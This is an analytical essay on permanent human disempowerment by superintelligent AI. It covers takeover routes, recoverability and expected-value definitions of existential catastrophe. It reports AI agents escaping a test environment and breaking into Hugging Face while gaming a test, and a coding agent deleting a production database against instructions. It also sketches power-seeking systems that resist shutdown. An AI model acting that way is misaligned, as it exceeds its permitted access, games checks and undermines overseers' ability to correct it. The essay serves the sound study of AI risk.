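# Permanent human disempowerment by advanced AI: how bad it would be, and what the chance of recovery is worth

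## What human disempowerment by a superintelligent system means

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humans as a whole no longer have a decisive say over the course of civilization, whether or not they live well. That power could pass to a superintelligent system, which is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that far surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. Humans would survive, but under the system's rule. How bad that would be depends partly on how their lives go and partly on whether they could ever regain that power.

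Suppose such a system runs the world in 2100 and treats people kindly. Everyone has a good house and excellent medical care. People marry, play music, sit on village councils and argue about football. But the system decides how much energy civilization uses, which sciences it pursues, whether anyone settles other planets and how many humans there will be, and no vote, strike or petition has changed any of these decisions.

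Now suppose an equally powerful system has no interest in human welfare and has taken most of the farmland and electricity for its own projects. People again have no say. They live in crowded settlements, hungry and often ill, and some work for the system under threat.

Both worlds count as disempowerment, because the definition depends on who controls civilization, not on how well people live. Neither counts as extinction, because people are still alive, their lives can go well or badly, and they might conceivably regain control. Some writers use "disempowerment" to cover extinction too, on the ground that the dead determine nothing, but this obscures an important difference. The definition also excludes a human dictator who ruled everyone else with the help of obedient machines, because a human would still be deciding, even though most people would have lost their say.

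### Power over and power to

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) uses an old philosophical distinction between two kinds of power, which helps describe what the people in these two worlds have lost. One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. A party has *power to* do things to the extent that it can take a broad range of actions, and Bales cares most about the ability to build a flourishing life.

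Being under someone's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for its good. Such a coach does not disempower the players. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over someone, and "incapacitation" for losing the power to get food and shelter, form friendships and build a meaningful life. He adds "disenfranchisement", the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which applies to the species rather than to any one person. Of the three, disenfranchisement is closest to disempowerment as defined above.

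Because of this distinction, the existence of a very capable AI doesn't by itself show that humans have lost anything. One party gains dominance only at another's expense, but it can gain the power to do things without taking power from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and leaves other people more capable than before. Anyone arguing that AI would disempower humans therefore has to explain how its abilities would displace human influence.

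The people in the miserable world have lost on every count, since they work under threat, can't build decent lives, and have no influence over what happens. But disempowerment doesn't require threats. Bales points out that a sufficiently advanced system might have little to gain from human labor and little to fear from human resistance, and so little reason to control anyone. It could still take the land and the energy. Humans would then be incapacitated through neglect, much as animals are when a forest becomes a parking lot.

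People in the comfortable world have lost their influence over civilization but kept most of their power to live well day by day, and with better medicine they may have more of that power than anyone has today. Whether the system also dominates them depends on what makes power illegitimate. It could override anybody at any time, and on one influential view in political philosophy, that ability is enough for domination even if the system never uses it. Bales also describes a stricter view of benefit, on which power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it for their sake, and a looser one, on which it is not domination if they in fact benefit. A system that keeps people contented because contented people cause no trouble would dominate them on the stricter view but not on the looser one. Bales sides with the stricter view, but adds that one must weigh the harm of domination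 against the benefits that come with it. He mostly leaves open how bad any of these losses would be, and whether comfort could make up for them is a separate dispute.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it comes in degrees and at different levels. Someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The inhabitants of the comfortable world set and reach personal goals, such as earning a degree or planting a garden, but they can't set a goal for civilization and see it carried out.

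In one borderline case, humans still vote on everything and the system always obeys, but it has spent decades shaping what they want. Bales doesn't classify this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. It looks more like disempowerment if the test is whether humans have a decisive say, because the system chose the wishes that their votes express.

### Two routes to the same state

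In the sudden version, AI systems seize power. Bales sketches an argument for why this might happen. Developers build systems that choose actions to promote some goal, or training produces such systems unintentionally. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so many of these systems would have reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching the systems off. By the time they tried, they might outperform humans in many domains, outnumber them, and operate inside armies and economies, so they could succeed if they coordinated. Nobody has a reliable method for giving such systems goals that include respect for human flourishing. Bales doesn't find the argument decisive, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He also notes that a system would have much reason to take over civilization only if its goals covered long periods and large scales. A trading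 program whose only goal is to give one piece of stock advice within the next minute would gain little from doing so.

Humans could also lose power gradually, without any AI plotting to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not run without human labor and thought. Wages and other payments for labor make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%, so the American economy consists largely of people making things for people. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that didn't. Wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as consumers. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Each loss would make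 the next one easier, since companies that profit from replacing people could spend the proceeds on influencing law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also think the result could be effectively irreversible, but that claim needs its own argument.

Either route could lead to comfort or to misery. Kulveit and colleagues separate "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while gradually losing influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich in the statistics. Unlike a coup, the gradual route could end with many competing AI systems, none of which governs anything, so humans would have lost their say without gaining a ruler. If those systems came to act together, or one of them won out, humans would live under a ruling system, as they would after a coup. The route matters a great deal for preventing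 disempowerment, but much less for judging what life under such a system would be worth.

### Expected value

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so judging how much is at stake requires considering both how bad each one would be and how likely it is. The standard way to combine the two is expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

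Put a future in which humans keep their say at 100, and extinction at 0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the comfortable world is worth 40 and the miserable one −100, the minus sign meaning that it is worse than having no people at all. With a 90% chance that humans keep their say and a 10% chance of the comfortable world, the expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94.

Compared with a guarantee of keeping control, a 10% chance of the comfortable world gives an expected loss of 6. If the 10% outcome is extinction instead, the expected value is 90, a loss of 10. If it is the miserable world, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80, a loss of 20. The largest loss is more than three times the smallest, even though the probability is 10% in each case. A 3% chance of the miserable world gives an expected loss of 0.03 × 200 = 6, the same as a 10% chance of the comfortable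 one.

The result is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Someone who thought the comfortable world was as good as human self-rule would give it 100 instead of 40 and find no loss.

### What the surveys have asked

Most published estimates give the probability of disempowerment but not how bad it would be. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question on this subject is what probability they assign to future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...".

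The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asked the questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question (1,489 answers in total), 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

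People still quote the 2023 round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents. The median has since doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, and one of the four related questions in 2023 had already produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Researchers probably did become somewhat more concerned, but it would be rash to say they think the danger has doubled.

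The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the sample comes. Selection can change the results a lot. When attendees at a public event at Harvard were asked an adapted version of the question beforehand, their mean answer was 50.5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes in part to the kind of people who attend. Language models probably don't provide an independent check either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10.0% from 241 models, but warns that they are likely echoing their training data, including published expert polls.

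Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames the question, and relays the wider complaint that speculative futures draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. AI Impacts replies that its differently worded questions get similar answers. That is a fair reply to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but the question still combines extinction and disempowerment in one total. Respondents may also interpret the word "similarly" in the question differently. Someone who finds a comfortable world without human control tolerable may leave it out, while someone who regards any permanent loss of control as a catastrophe will include it.

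So the 10% could be nearly all extinction, or it could include much subordination, comfortable or not. On the illustrative values above, that is the difference between an expected loss of 6 and one of 20. Individual forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of "doom" from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that the word may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

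### Where AI stood in late 2026

In April 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half, with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert in its survey gave even odds that models could complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22.3% thought that AI at the level of a well-trained human already existed and 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. The poll is small, so it is only a rough guide to opinion.

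Over the summer, OpenAI models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

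Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world. They also argue that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control over an AI system. Disempowerment would take far more, and no existing AI system rules humans. After the break-in, OpenAI investigated its agents, published what it found and decided for itself when to release its next model.

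## What makes a loss of control permanent

A superintelligent system that took over civilization might rule for ten years, for ten thousand, or until the last human died. People who fear the worst of these outcomes often call it "permanent", but the word can mean four different things. In the strict sense, human subordination is permanent if it lasts for the rest of humanity's future. The word can also mean that subordination is irreversible, so that nothing humans could realistically do would undo it, that it lasts a very long time, or that humans have not yet regained control, which leaves open whether they will.

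A loss of control is permanent if humans never regain control, and irreversible if they are unable to regain it by their own efforts. If an AI system took over in 2100 and an asteroid killed everyone in 2101, the loss would be permanent even though it lasted only a year. If the system instead ruled for ten thousand years and then broke down, and humans governed themselves for another million, the loss would not be permanent. It could still have been irreversible the whole time the system ruled, if no revolt could have succeeded and humans did nothing to cause the breakdown.

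### How subordination can end

A regime can end without any benefit to the people living under it. In Example A of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance. They stipulate that escape is impossible (even a slight chance would make the case harder to classify). After thousands of years, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades, and everyone dies. They don't specify who runs the regime, which could as easily be a superintelligent system as a group of humans.

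In Example A, the regime collapses but humanity dies out, so this does not count as escape, which requires humans to survive the end of their subordination. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to count the regime's rise, rather than the eruption, as the existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could be worth), because once the regime was in place, something was bound to wipe out humanity sooner or later. This is plausible if free humans would have survived by storing enough food or settling other planets. If the same eruption would have killed them anyway, the regime made thousands of years much worse, but the eruption destroyed the rest of humanity's future.

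In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) argues that "permanent" and "unrecoverable" are superfluous categories. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfill its potential. Arepo says that, on this view, most of the loss comes from dying out much earlier than necessary, so it might as well be called premature extinction. The argument applies well to Example A, but less well to a ruling system that keeps humans alive for as long as the universe allows. Arepo concedes that a government ruling until the heat death of the universe would be an exception, but takes Ord to regard it as implausible. That exception is harder to dismiss if the ruler is superintelligent.

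Humans might also regain their freedom after permanently losing most of the value of their future. Suppose a ruling AI system spends centuries turning most of the resources within reach into machinery for its own projects, and then shuts down. If humanity's future was worth 100 before the takeover and the best humans can now achieve is worth 10, they are free but haven't recovered, because recovery requires regaining most of the lost value.

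Recoverability therefore depends both on how likely recovery is and on how much humans could still regain. If we ignore the value of life under the system's rule, a 90% chance of escaping to a future worth 10 has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A 20% chance of escaping to a future worth 80 has an expected value of 0.2 × 80 = 16, so it is the better prospect even though escape is much less likely.

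Writers disagree about how much humanity must regain to count as recovered. Arepo complains that they use "recovery" for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining a space program that could colonize other worlds, and thinks what matters is whether civilization would still reach the stars. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require only enough capacity to support a viable human future, which needn't resemble today's civilization. Freed humans with hospitals, parliaments and a modest industrial economy might meet this standard but not Arepo's. The disagreement is partly about value. Someone who mostly wants the future to hold a good life for everyone on Earth can consider humanity recovered even if it never settles other planets.

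In a third case, the ruling system would hand back control if humans asked, although it could refuse. This escape is a release, because it happens through the system's own decision. The subordination is reversible as things stand, but it could still turn out to be permanent. People might be too comfortable to ask, unable to agree on a joint request, or wrongly convinced that the system would refuse. The system's goals might also change before anyone asked, and the request would then fail. Humans strong enough to remove the system would not face that risk.

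### What people could know at the time

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to recover so far doesn't show that a loss of control is permanent. Suppose a ruling system has been in power for five hundred years and every attempt to remove it has failed. One should then report only that humans haven't recovered by that date. To call the loss irreversible, one needs to explain why every realistic route back would stay closed.

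If people tried for five centuries to escape an AI system's control and failed, that would be evidence that escape is unlikely, because somebody would probably have managed it if it were easy. But the same history is compatible with a system that nobody can ever remove and with one that will break down next year.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence humans have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. People could have almost no influence today but a good chance of regaining it, or have plenty and be about to give it up permanently. Even a very low chance of recovery doesn't mean that recovery is impossible.

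Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that someone who had just watched an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover might naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but couldn't be certain that it would last. Lock-in means that a state of the world has become stable enough to persist for a very long time. In her "Secret lock-in" case, dictators use powerful AI to make their rule unbreakable, and only their inner circle knows. People form a resistance movement and reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes, and they could keep hoping for this until humanity ends.

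In Secret lock-in, humans hold the power rather than a superintelligent system, but people living under such a system could be mistaken in the same way. If they discovered the truth, they would feel that something terrible had happened that day. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery is only evidence of it. She admits that one could reasonably call the discovery a catastrophe too.

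People can also be too pessimistic about whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", but a path can exist without being clear. In a scenario cited by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Nobody has an obvious way back in, but humans eventually pull the affected systems offline and gradually recover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require the path back to be unclear. Under its definition, humans need only have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a loss of control could end within an hour.

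### Vast losses that end

A loss can be as bad as extinction without being permanent. In Greaves's case "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates more people during the 21st century than are expected to live from 2200 onwards. These people live in unrelieved torture and have no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

Suppose everyone who lives after 2200 has a total well-being of 100 units and the sadist's victims have a total of −100. Ignoring everyone else, the sum is zero, the same as if humanity had painlessly died out before any of this happened. So the sadist's actions would count as an existential catastrophe on any definition based only on how much expected value an event destroys.

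Greaves doesn't find this absurd, but she sees a reason to exclude the case, which is that it is unrealistic. The catastrophes people worry about would depress welfare across humanity's whole future, and requiring permanence would keep attention on those. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition already refers to "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential, and Ord intends something similar. One could go further and require irreversibility. Greaves points out that each added condition makes a definition more informative but also more complicated and less widely applicable.

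The phrase "permanent loss" is also ambiguous. In one sense the loss in the sadist's world is permanent, because nothing that happens later can undo the victims' suffering. That suffering lowers the total value from the 2020s onwards by the same amount, however well people live after 2200. A second test is to choose any later date and ask whether a large part of the value of the future from then on is missing. In the sadist's world nothing is missing after 2200, so the loss isn't permanent by this test. In the world where a ruling system used up the resources, much is missing at every later date, even though humans are free. The second test is more useful for judging recovery, since humans can only regain value that is still in the future.

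The suffering the sadist caused would be just as terrible if a definition excluded that case. A ruling system that tortured people on that scale for a century and then vanished could do more harm than one that ruled mildly forever.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, propose that policymakers distinguish three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

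A *deviation* does limited harm and people can easily stop it. For example, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. A *bounded* loss of control, such as an AI system escalating a war might be, does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A *strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four are strict, and all of them end in human extinction.

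This is a sensible way to separate a deleted database from the end of humanity, but it doesn't measure recoverability. Stix and colleagues define persistence as the difficulty of stopping harm while it is still spreading, and they explicitly exclude the difficulty of repairing it afterwards. If a ruling AI system used up most resources and then shut down, it would stop doing harm, but humans couldn't undo the harm already done. Stix and colleagues also used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart can't separate a brief disaster from a lasting one that does equal damage. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. A comfortable world under permanent AI rule would be hard to place on the chart anyway, since its economy might be booming.

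Even an accurate measure of recoverability could mislead on its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control and humans recover in 80% of such cases. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Now suppose better safeguards, which prevent mostly the milder catastrophes, reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 3%. Humans recover from only half of those that remain, so the chance of one without recovery is 1.5%. Recoverability has dropped from 80% to 50%, but humans are safer. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend looking at the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of recovery together.

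Whether control can be regained also depends heavily on whether the AI system resists correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) argues that a system that actively resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. The paper assesses 19 studies of properties that could contribute to such resistance, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judges loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, and none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside the laboratory.

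The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment and spread beyond it. Roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and the company began stopping the test runs, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also quarantined the main model involved. So people can lose control of capable AI systems for days without realizing it and still regain it. But the incident is weak evidence about whether they could remove a system determined to stay in power, because these agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The outside investigators examined only July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes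 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so they can't confirm what happened in the days before the alarm. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, which might eventually lead to a takeover (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). This is her personal forecast, and several of its steps are speculative. But she also notes that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from humans, and that a group that did might not give such a clear warning.

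## How a small chance of escape changes the assessment

Suppose a superintelligent system takes over and humans have a 1% chance of ever getting free. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe depend on whether humanity has lost its potential, and a 1% chance of escape leaves some potential in place. The takeover may therefore not meet those definitions, even though it seems natural to call it an existential catastrophe.

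Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. This includes cases in which nobody dies. In a "flawed realization", for example, humanity develops nearly the most advanced technology possible but achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can feasibly fix this afterwards.

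Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly than Bostrom, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). In *The precipice* (2020), he describes losing this potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One such future is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

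Cotton-Barratt and Ord test Bostrom's definition with a variant of their Example A, in which nobody can escape the regime. In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, but humanity has a slight chance of ever escaping. If we say this isn't an existential catastrophe, we exclude something we have the same reasons to avoid. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes and recovers, we have called a temporary loss permanent.

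Bostrom's remarks leave it unclear whether Example B is a catastrophe from the start. One remark suggests that it is, because a slight chance of escape may not be a feasible way of putting things right. But he also writes that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology lying unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". On that wording, we would have to wait and see whether the situation is reversed. The first remark treats a catastrophe as irreversible and the second treats it as permanent, and Example B could be irreversible in the first sense without turning out to be permanent.

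Ord addresses the problem in his definition. In the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, the definition includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", as long as most of our potential is gone and very little remains. He leaves the thresholds vague and deliberately doesn't define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. So a 1% chance of escape presumably counts as remote, but it is unclear whether a 10% or 30% chance would.

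### What "potential" could mean

Greaves considers three ways to define potential precisely. The simplest defines humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. Potential can then fall but never rise, because a future that is already impossible can't become possible later. For example, if you skip a party where you would have met the love of your life, you may permanently lose the chance of a future with that person.

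Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. If they do, the future may be nearly as good as the best one possible before the takeover, and this is the best future still possible. On this reading, the dictatorship has destroyed almost none of humanity's potential and is not an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that the reading must be wrong.

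It also has the problem that hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put everyone back together, atom by atom. If that counts as a possible future, then extinction doesn't reduce humanity's potential either. We could count only realistic possibilities, but that already means weighing futures by how likely they are, since a realistic possibility is one with a high enough probability.

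Greaves favors reading "potential" as expected value. The 1% chance of overthrowing the dictatorship then counts for only 1% of the value that success would bring. She thinks that once we understand potential this way, we might as well drop the word and define existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already done so in 2015, defining it as an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

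Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows the best possible course of action. Ord discusses something like this in a note. It fits one ordinary use of "potential", since a gifted student who never opens a book still has great potential. But Greaves rejects it because assuming ideal conduct excludes many of the catastrophes people worry about, which are catastrophes precisely because humans wouldn't act well.

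The ruling system that would release humans if they asked illustrates the problem. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the system is worth 5, and the chance that people will ever agree to ask is only 2%. Under the best policy they would ask tomorrow, so on the best-policy reading their future is still worth 100 and the takeover has done no harm. The expected value of their future is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.9. The gap between 6.9 and 100 is important for the people who could ask, but 6.9 is much closer to the truth about how bad the takeover was.

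### Working out the loss

Keep extinction at 0 and the future that humans would have had without the takeover at 100. Suppose life under the ruling system is worth 5, and there is a 1% chance of an escape that restores everything. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that any escape happens soon enough that nothing is lost in the meantime (a chance that recurs every year needs a longer calculation). After the takeover, the expected value of the future is

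0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The takeover has destroyed 94.05% of the expected value, compared with 95% if there were no chance of escape. The chance of escape therefore makes very little difference to how bad the takeover is. On the expected-value definition, the regime's rise in Example B is clearly an existential catastrophe, even though humans may escape.

The 5 in this calculation has to include everything of value in a future under the ruling system, not only the welfare of the humans in it. Greaves points out that even an AI takeover that wiped out humanity needn't be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Someone who expected the ruling system to create such beings would put the value of its rule far above 5.

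The 100 is also an expected value, so it already allows for the chance that free humans would waste their opportunities or die out. Forethought's *better futures*, an essay on the value of the long-term future, takes the view that even if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Suppose we set the best feasible future at 100 instead, so that a free future is worth 10 in expectation, and keep the ruling system's future at 5. With a 1% chance of escape, the takeover then reduces the expected value from 10 to 5.05, a loss of just under half, compared with 94% under the earlier figures. Pessimism about free humans therefore makes a takeover look less bad, unless we are equally pessimistic about the ruling system.

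### If the hatch closes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also conclude from their definition that if humanity enters the regime of Example B and escape later becomes impossible, two existential catastrophes have occurred, because humanity lost most of its expected value when the regime arose and most of what remained when the chance of escape disappeared.

Whether this is right depends on how bad the AI's rule is. In the example above, the expected value is 5.95 while escape is still possible and 5 afterwards, a loss of only 16%. It would be a stretch to call this a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining value came from life under the system, which losing the chance of escape doesn't change.

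Now suppose life under the system is worth only 0.1. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.099, and almost all of it comes from the chance of escape. If escape becomes impossible, the value falls to 0.1, a loss of 91%. Here Cotton-Barratt and Ord's conclusion is correct. With a 1% chance of escape, losing that chance destroys more than half of the remaining value only if life under the system is worth less than about 0.99. They presumably had a grim regime in mind, but their conclusion doesn't hold for a comfortable one.

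However, the loss from closing the hatch is nearly the same in both examples, 0.95 points in the first and 0.999 in the second. In general, the loss is the probability of escape multiplied by the difference in value between a free future and a subordinate one, and that difference is close to 100 when subordination is worth little. The percentages differ so much because they divide similar losses by very different amounts of remaining value. Someone deciding how much effort to put into keeping the hatch open should look at the points, which come to about 1% of everything humanity had before the takeover. If that was an enormous amount, 1% of it is enormous too, whether or not losing it counts as a catastrophe.

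The percentages stop making sense when life under the system is worse than extinction. If it is worth −100, a 1% chance of escape gives the future an expected value of −98, so there is no positive value to lose a fraction of. Greaves measures the fraction lost against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. She assumes that this would be enormously bad, and she notes that anyone who denies it needs a different benchmark. People living under a rule worth −100 would have good reason to deny it. But removing their chance of escape would still lower the expected value by 2 points, about twice as much as in the other two examples, because the life they would escape is so much worse.

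### A formula for the threshold

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *q* be the value of life under the ruling system as a share of the value of a free future, and let *p* be the probability of an escape that restores everything. After the takeover, humanity keeps the share *q* if it doesn't escape and the whole if it does, so the expected share it keeps is

(1 − *p*) × *q* + *p*.

The share it loses is 1 minus this, which simplifies to

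(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, this is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, as before. A takeover could be less bad because life under the system might be worth something or because humans might escape from it. The formula treats these two possibilities symmetrically, and the loss is large only if both *q* and *p* are small. For example, a 40% chance of full recovery from a worthless world reduces the loss exactly as much as the certainty of staying in a world 40% as good as freedom.

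To turn this into a definition, we have to decide how large a "large fraction" is. Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. She considers the vagueness appropriate because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. But the choice matters a good deal, as the following figures show.

| Value of life under the system | Share lost at takeover with a 1% chance of escape | Share of the remainder lost if the hatch then closes | Takeover costs more than 50% if the chance of escape is below | Takeover costs more than 90% if the chance of escape is below |
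|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59% | 1.5% | 17% | (never) |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| −100 | 198% | (undefined) | 75% | 55% |

A comfortable world worth 40 can't count as an existential catastrophe on the 90% standard, because humanity loses only 60% even with no chance of escape. On the 50% standard, it counts unless the chance of escape is at least 17%. So two people can agree on every fact about a takeover, including how likely humans are to escape, and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because they use different thresholds or value life under the system differently. In his argument about power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe a separate premise, and the first row shows why someone might question it.

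If a takeover is worth −100, by contrast, the loss is nearly twice the original value of the future. The takeover can then count as a catastrophe on the 90% standard even if humans are more likely than not to escape. With a 54% chance of full recovery, for example, the loss is 2 × 0.46 = 92% of that value.

In the formula, escape restores everything. If the ruling system had instead used up most resources and left free humans a future worth only 10, a 1% chance of escape from a rule worth 5 would add just 0.05 points, for an expected value of 5.05. Removing the chance of escape would lower that value by about 1%.

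### Drawing the line

Arepo objects to interpreting "unrecoverable" in terms of probability, because there is no natural point at which the chance of recovery becomes low enough to qualify. Nobody knows our present chance of dying out prematurely. On some assumptions it is already so high that the expected value of the future is low, so by a probabilistic standard we may be in an unrecoverable state today. Arepo also finds it hard to imagine a realistic form of totalitarianism so secure that someone who strictly maximized expected value would give up on escaping it.

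The first part of this objection works well against sorting states of the world into recoverable and unrecoverable ones, but less well against a definition based on how much value an event destroys. If a takeover cuts humanity's chance of a great future from 5% to 0.05%, and no other future is worth much, then it destroys 99% of the expected value, even though the prospects were already poor.

But if the definition is based on events, whether something counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how we divide up history. Suppose humans lose control in two stages. First they give up most economic decisions, which destroys 80% of the expected value of their future. Then they give up political decisions, which destroys 80% of the remainder. They have lost 96% in total, which meets the 90% standard for an existential catastrophe if we treat the whole process as one event, but not if we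 treat each stage as a separate event. Convergence Analysis notes that existential catastrophes can be slow and needn't look catastrophic at the time, so this problem is likely to arise if humans lose power gradually.

For most purposes, it is better to state the size of the loss than to argue about whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. "The takeover would destroy about 94% of the expected value of the future, and a 10% chance of escape would reduce that loss to about 86%" is more informative than a yes or no, and it lets readers see which assumptions they would need to dispute.

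### If humans do escape

Suppose humans do overthrow the dictatorship, despite having only a 1% chance. If an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, anyone who called the takeover one was wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to say that the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the overthrow was an equally momentous "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They give the origin of life as an example, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of our planet's future. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better near the end of many fairy tales.

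In the example with a rule worth 5, escape raises the expected value from 5.95 to 100, almost a seventeenfold increase. Greaves thinks this is a natural way to describe what happened. At the time of the takeover, people had every reason to prevent it at almost any cost, and their later good luck doesn't show that they were wrong. But the takeover also turned out to do far less damage than they had expected. With the two terms one can say both things. (The escape doesn't make up for what people suffered in the meantime, which my simple figures leave out.)

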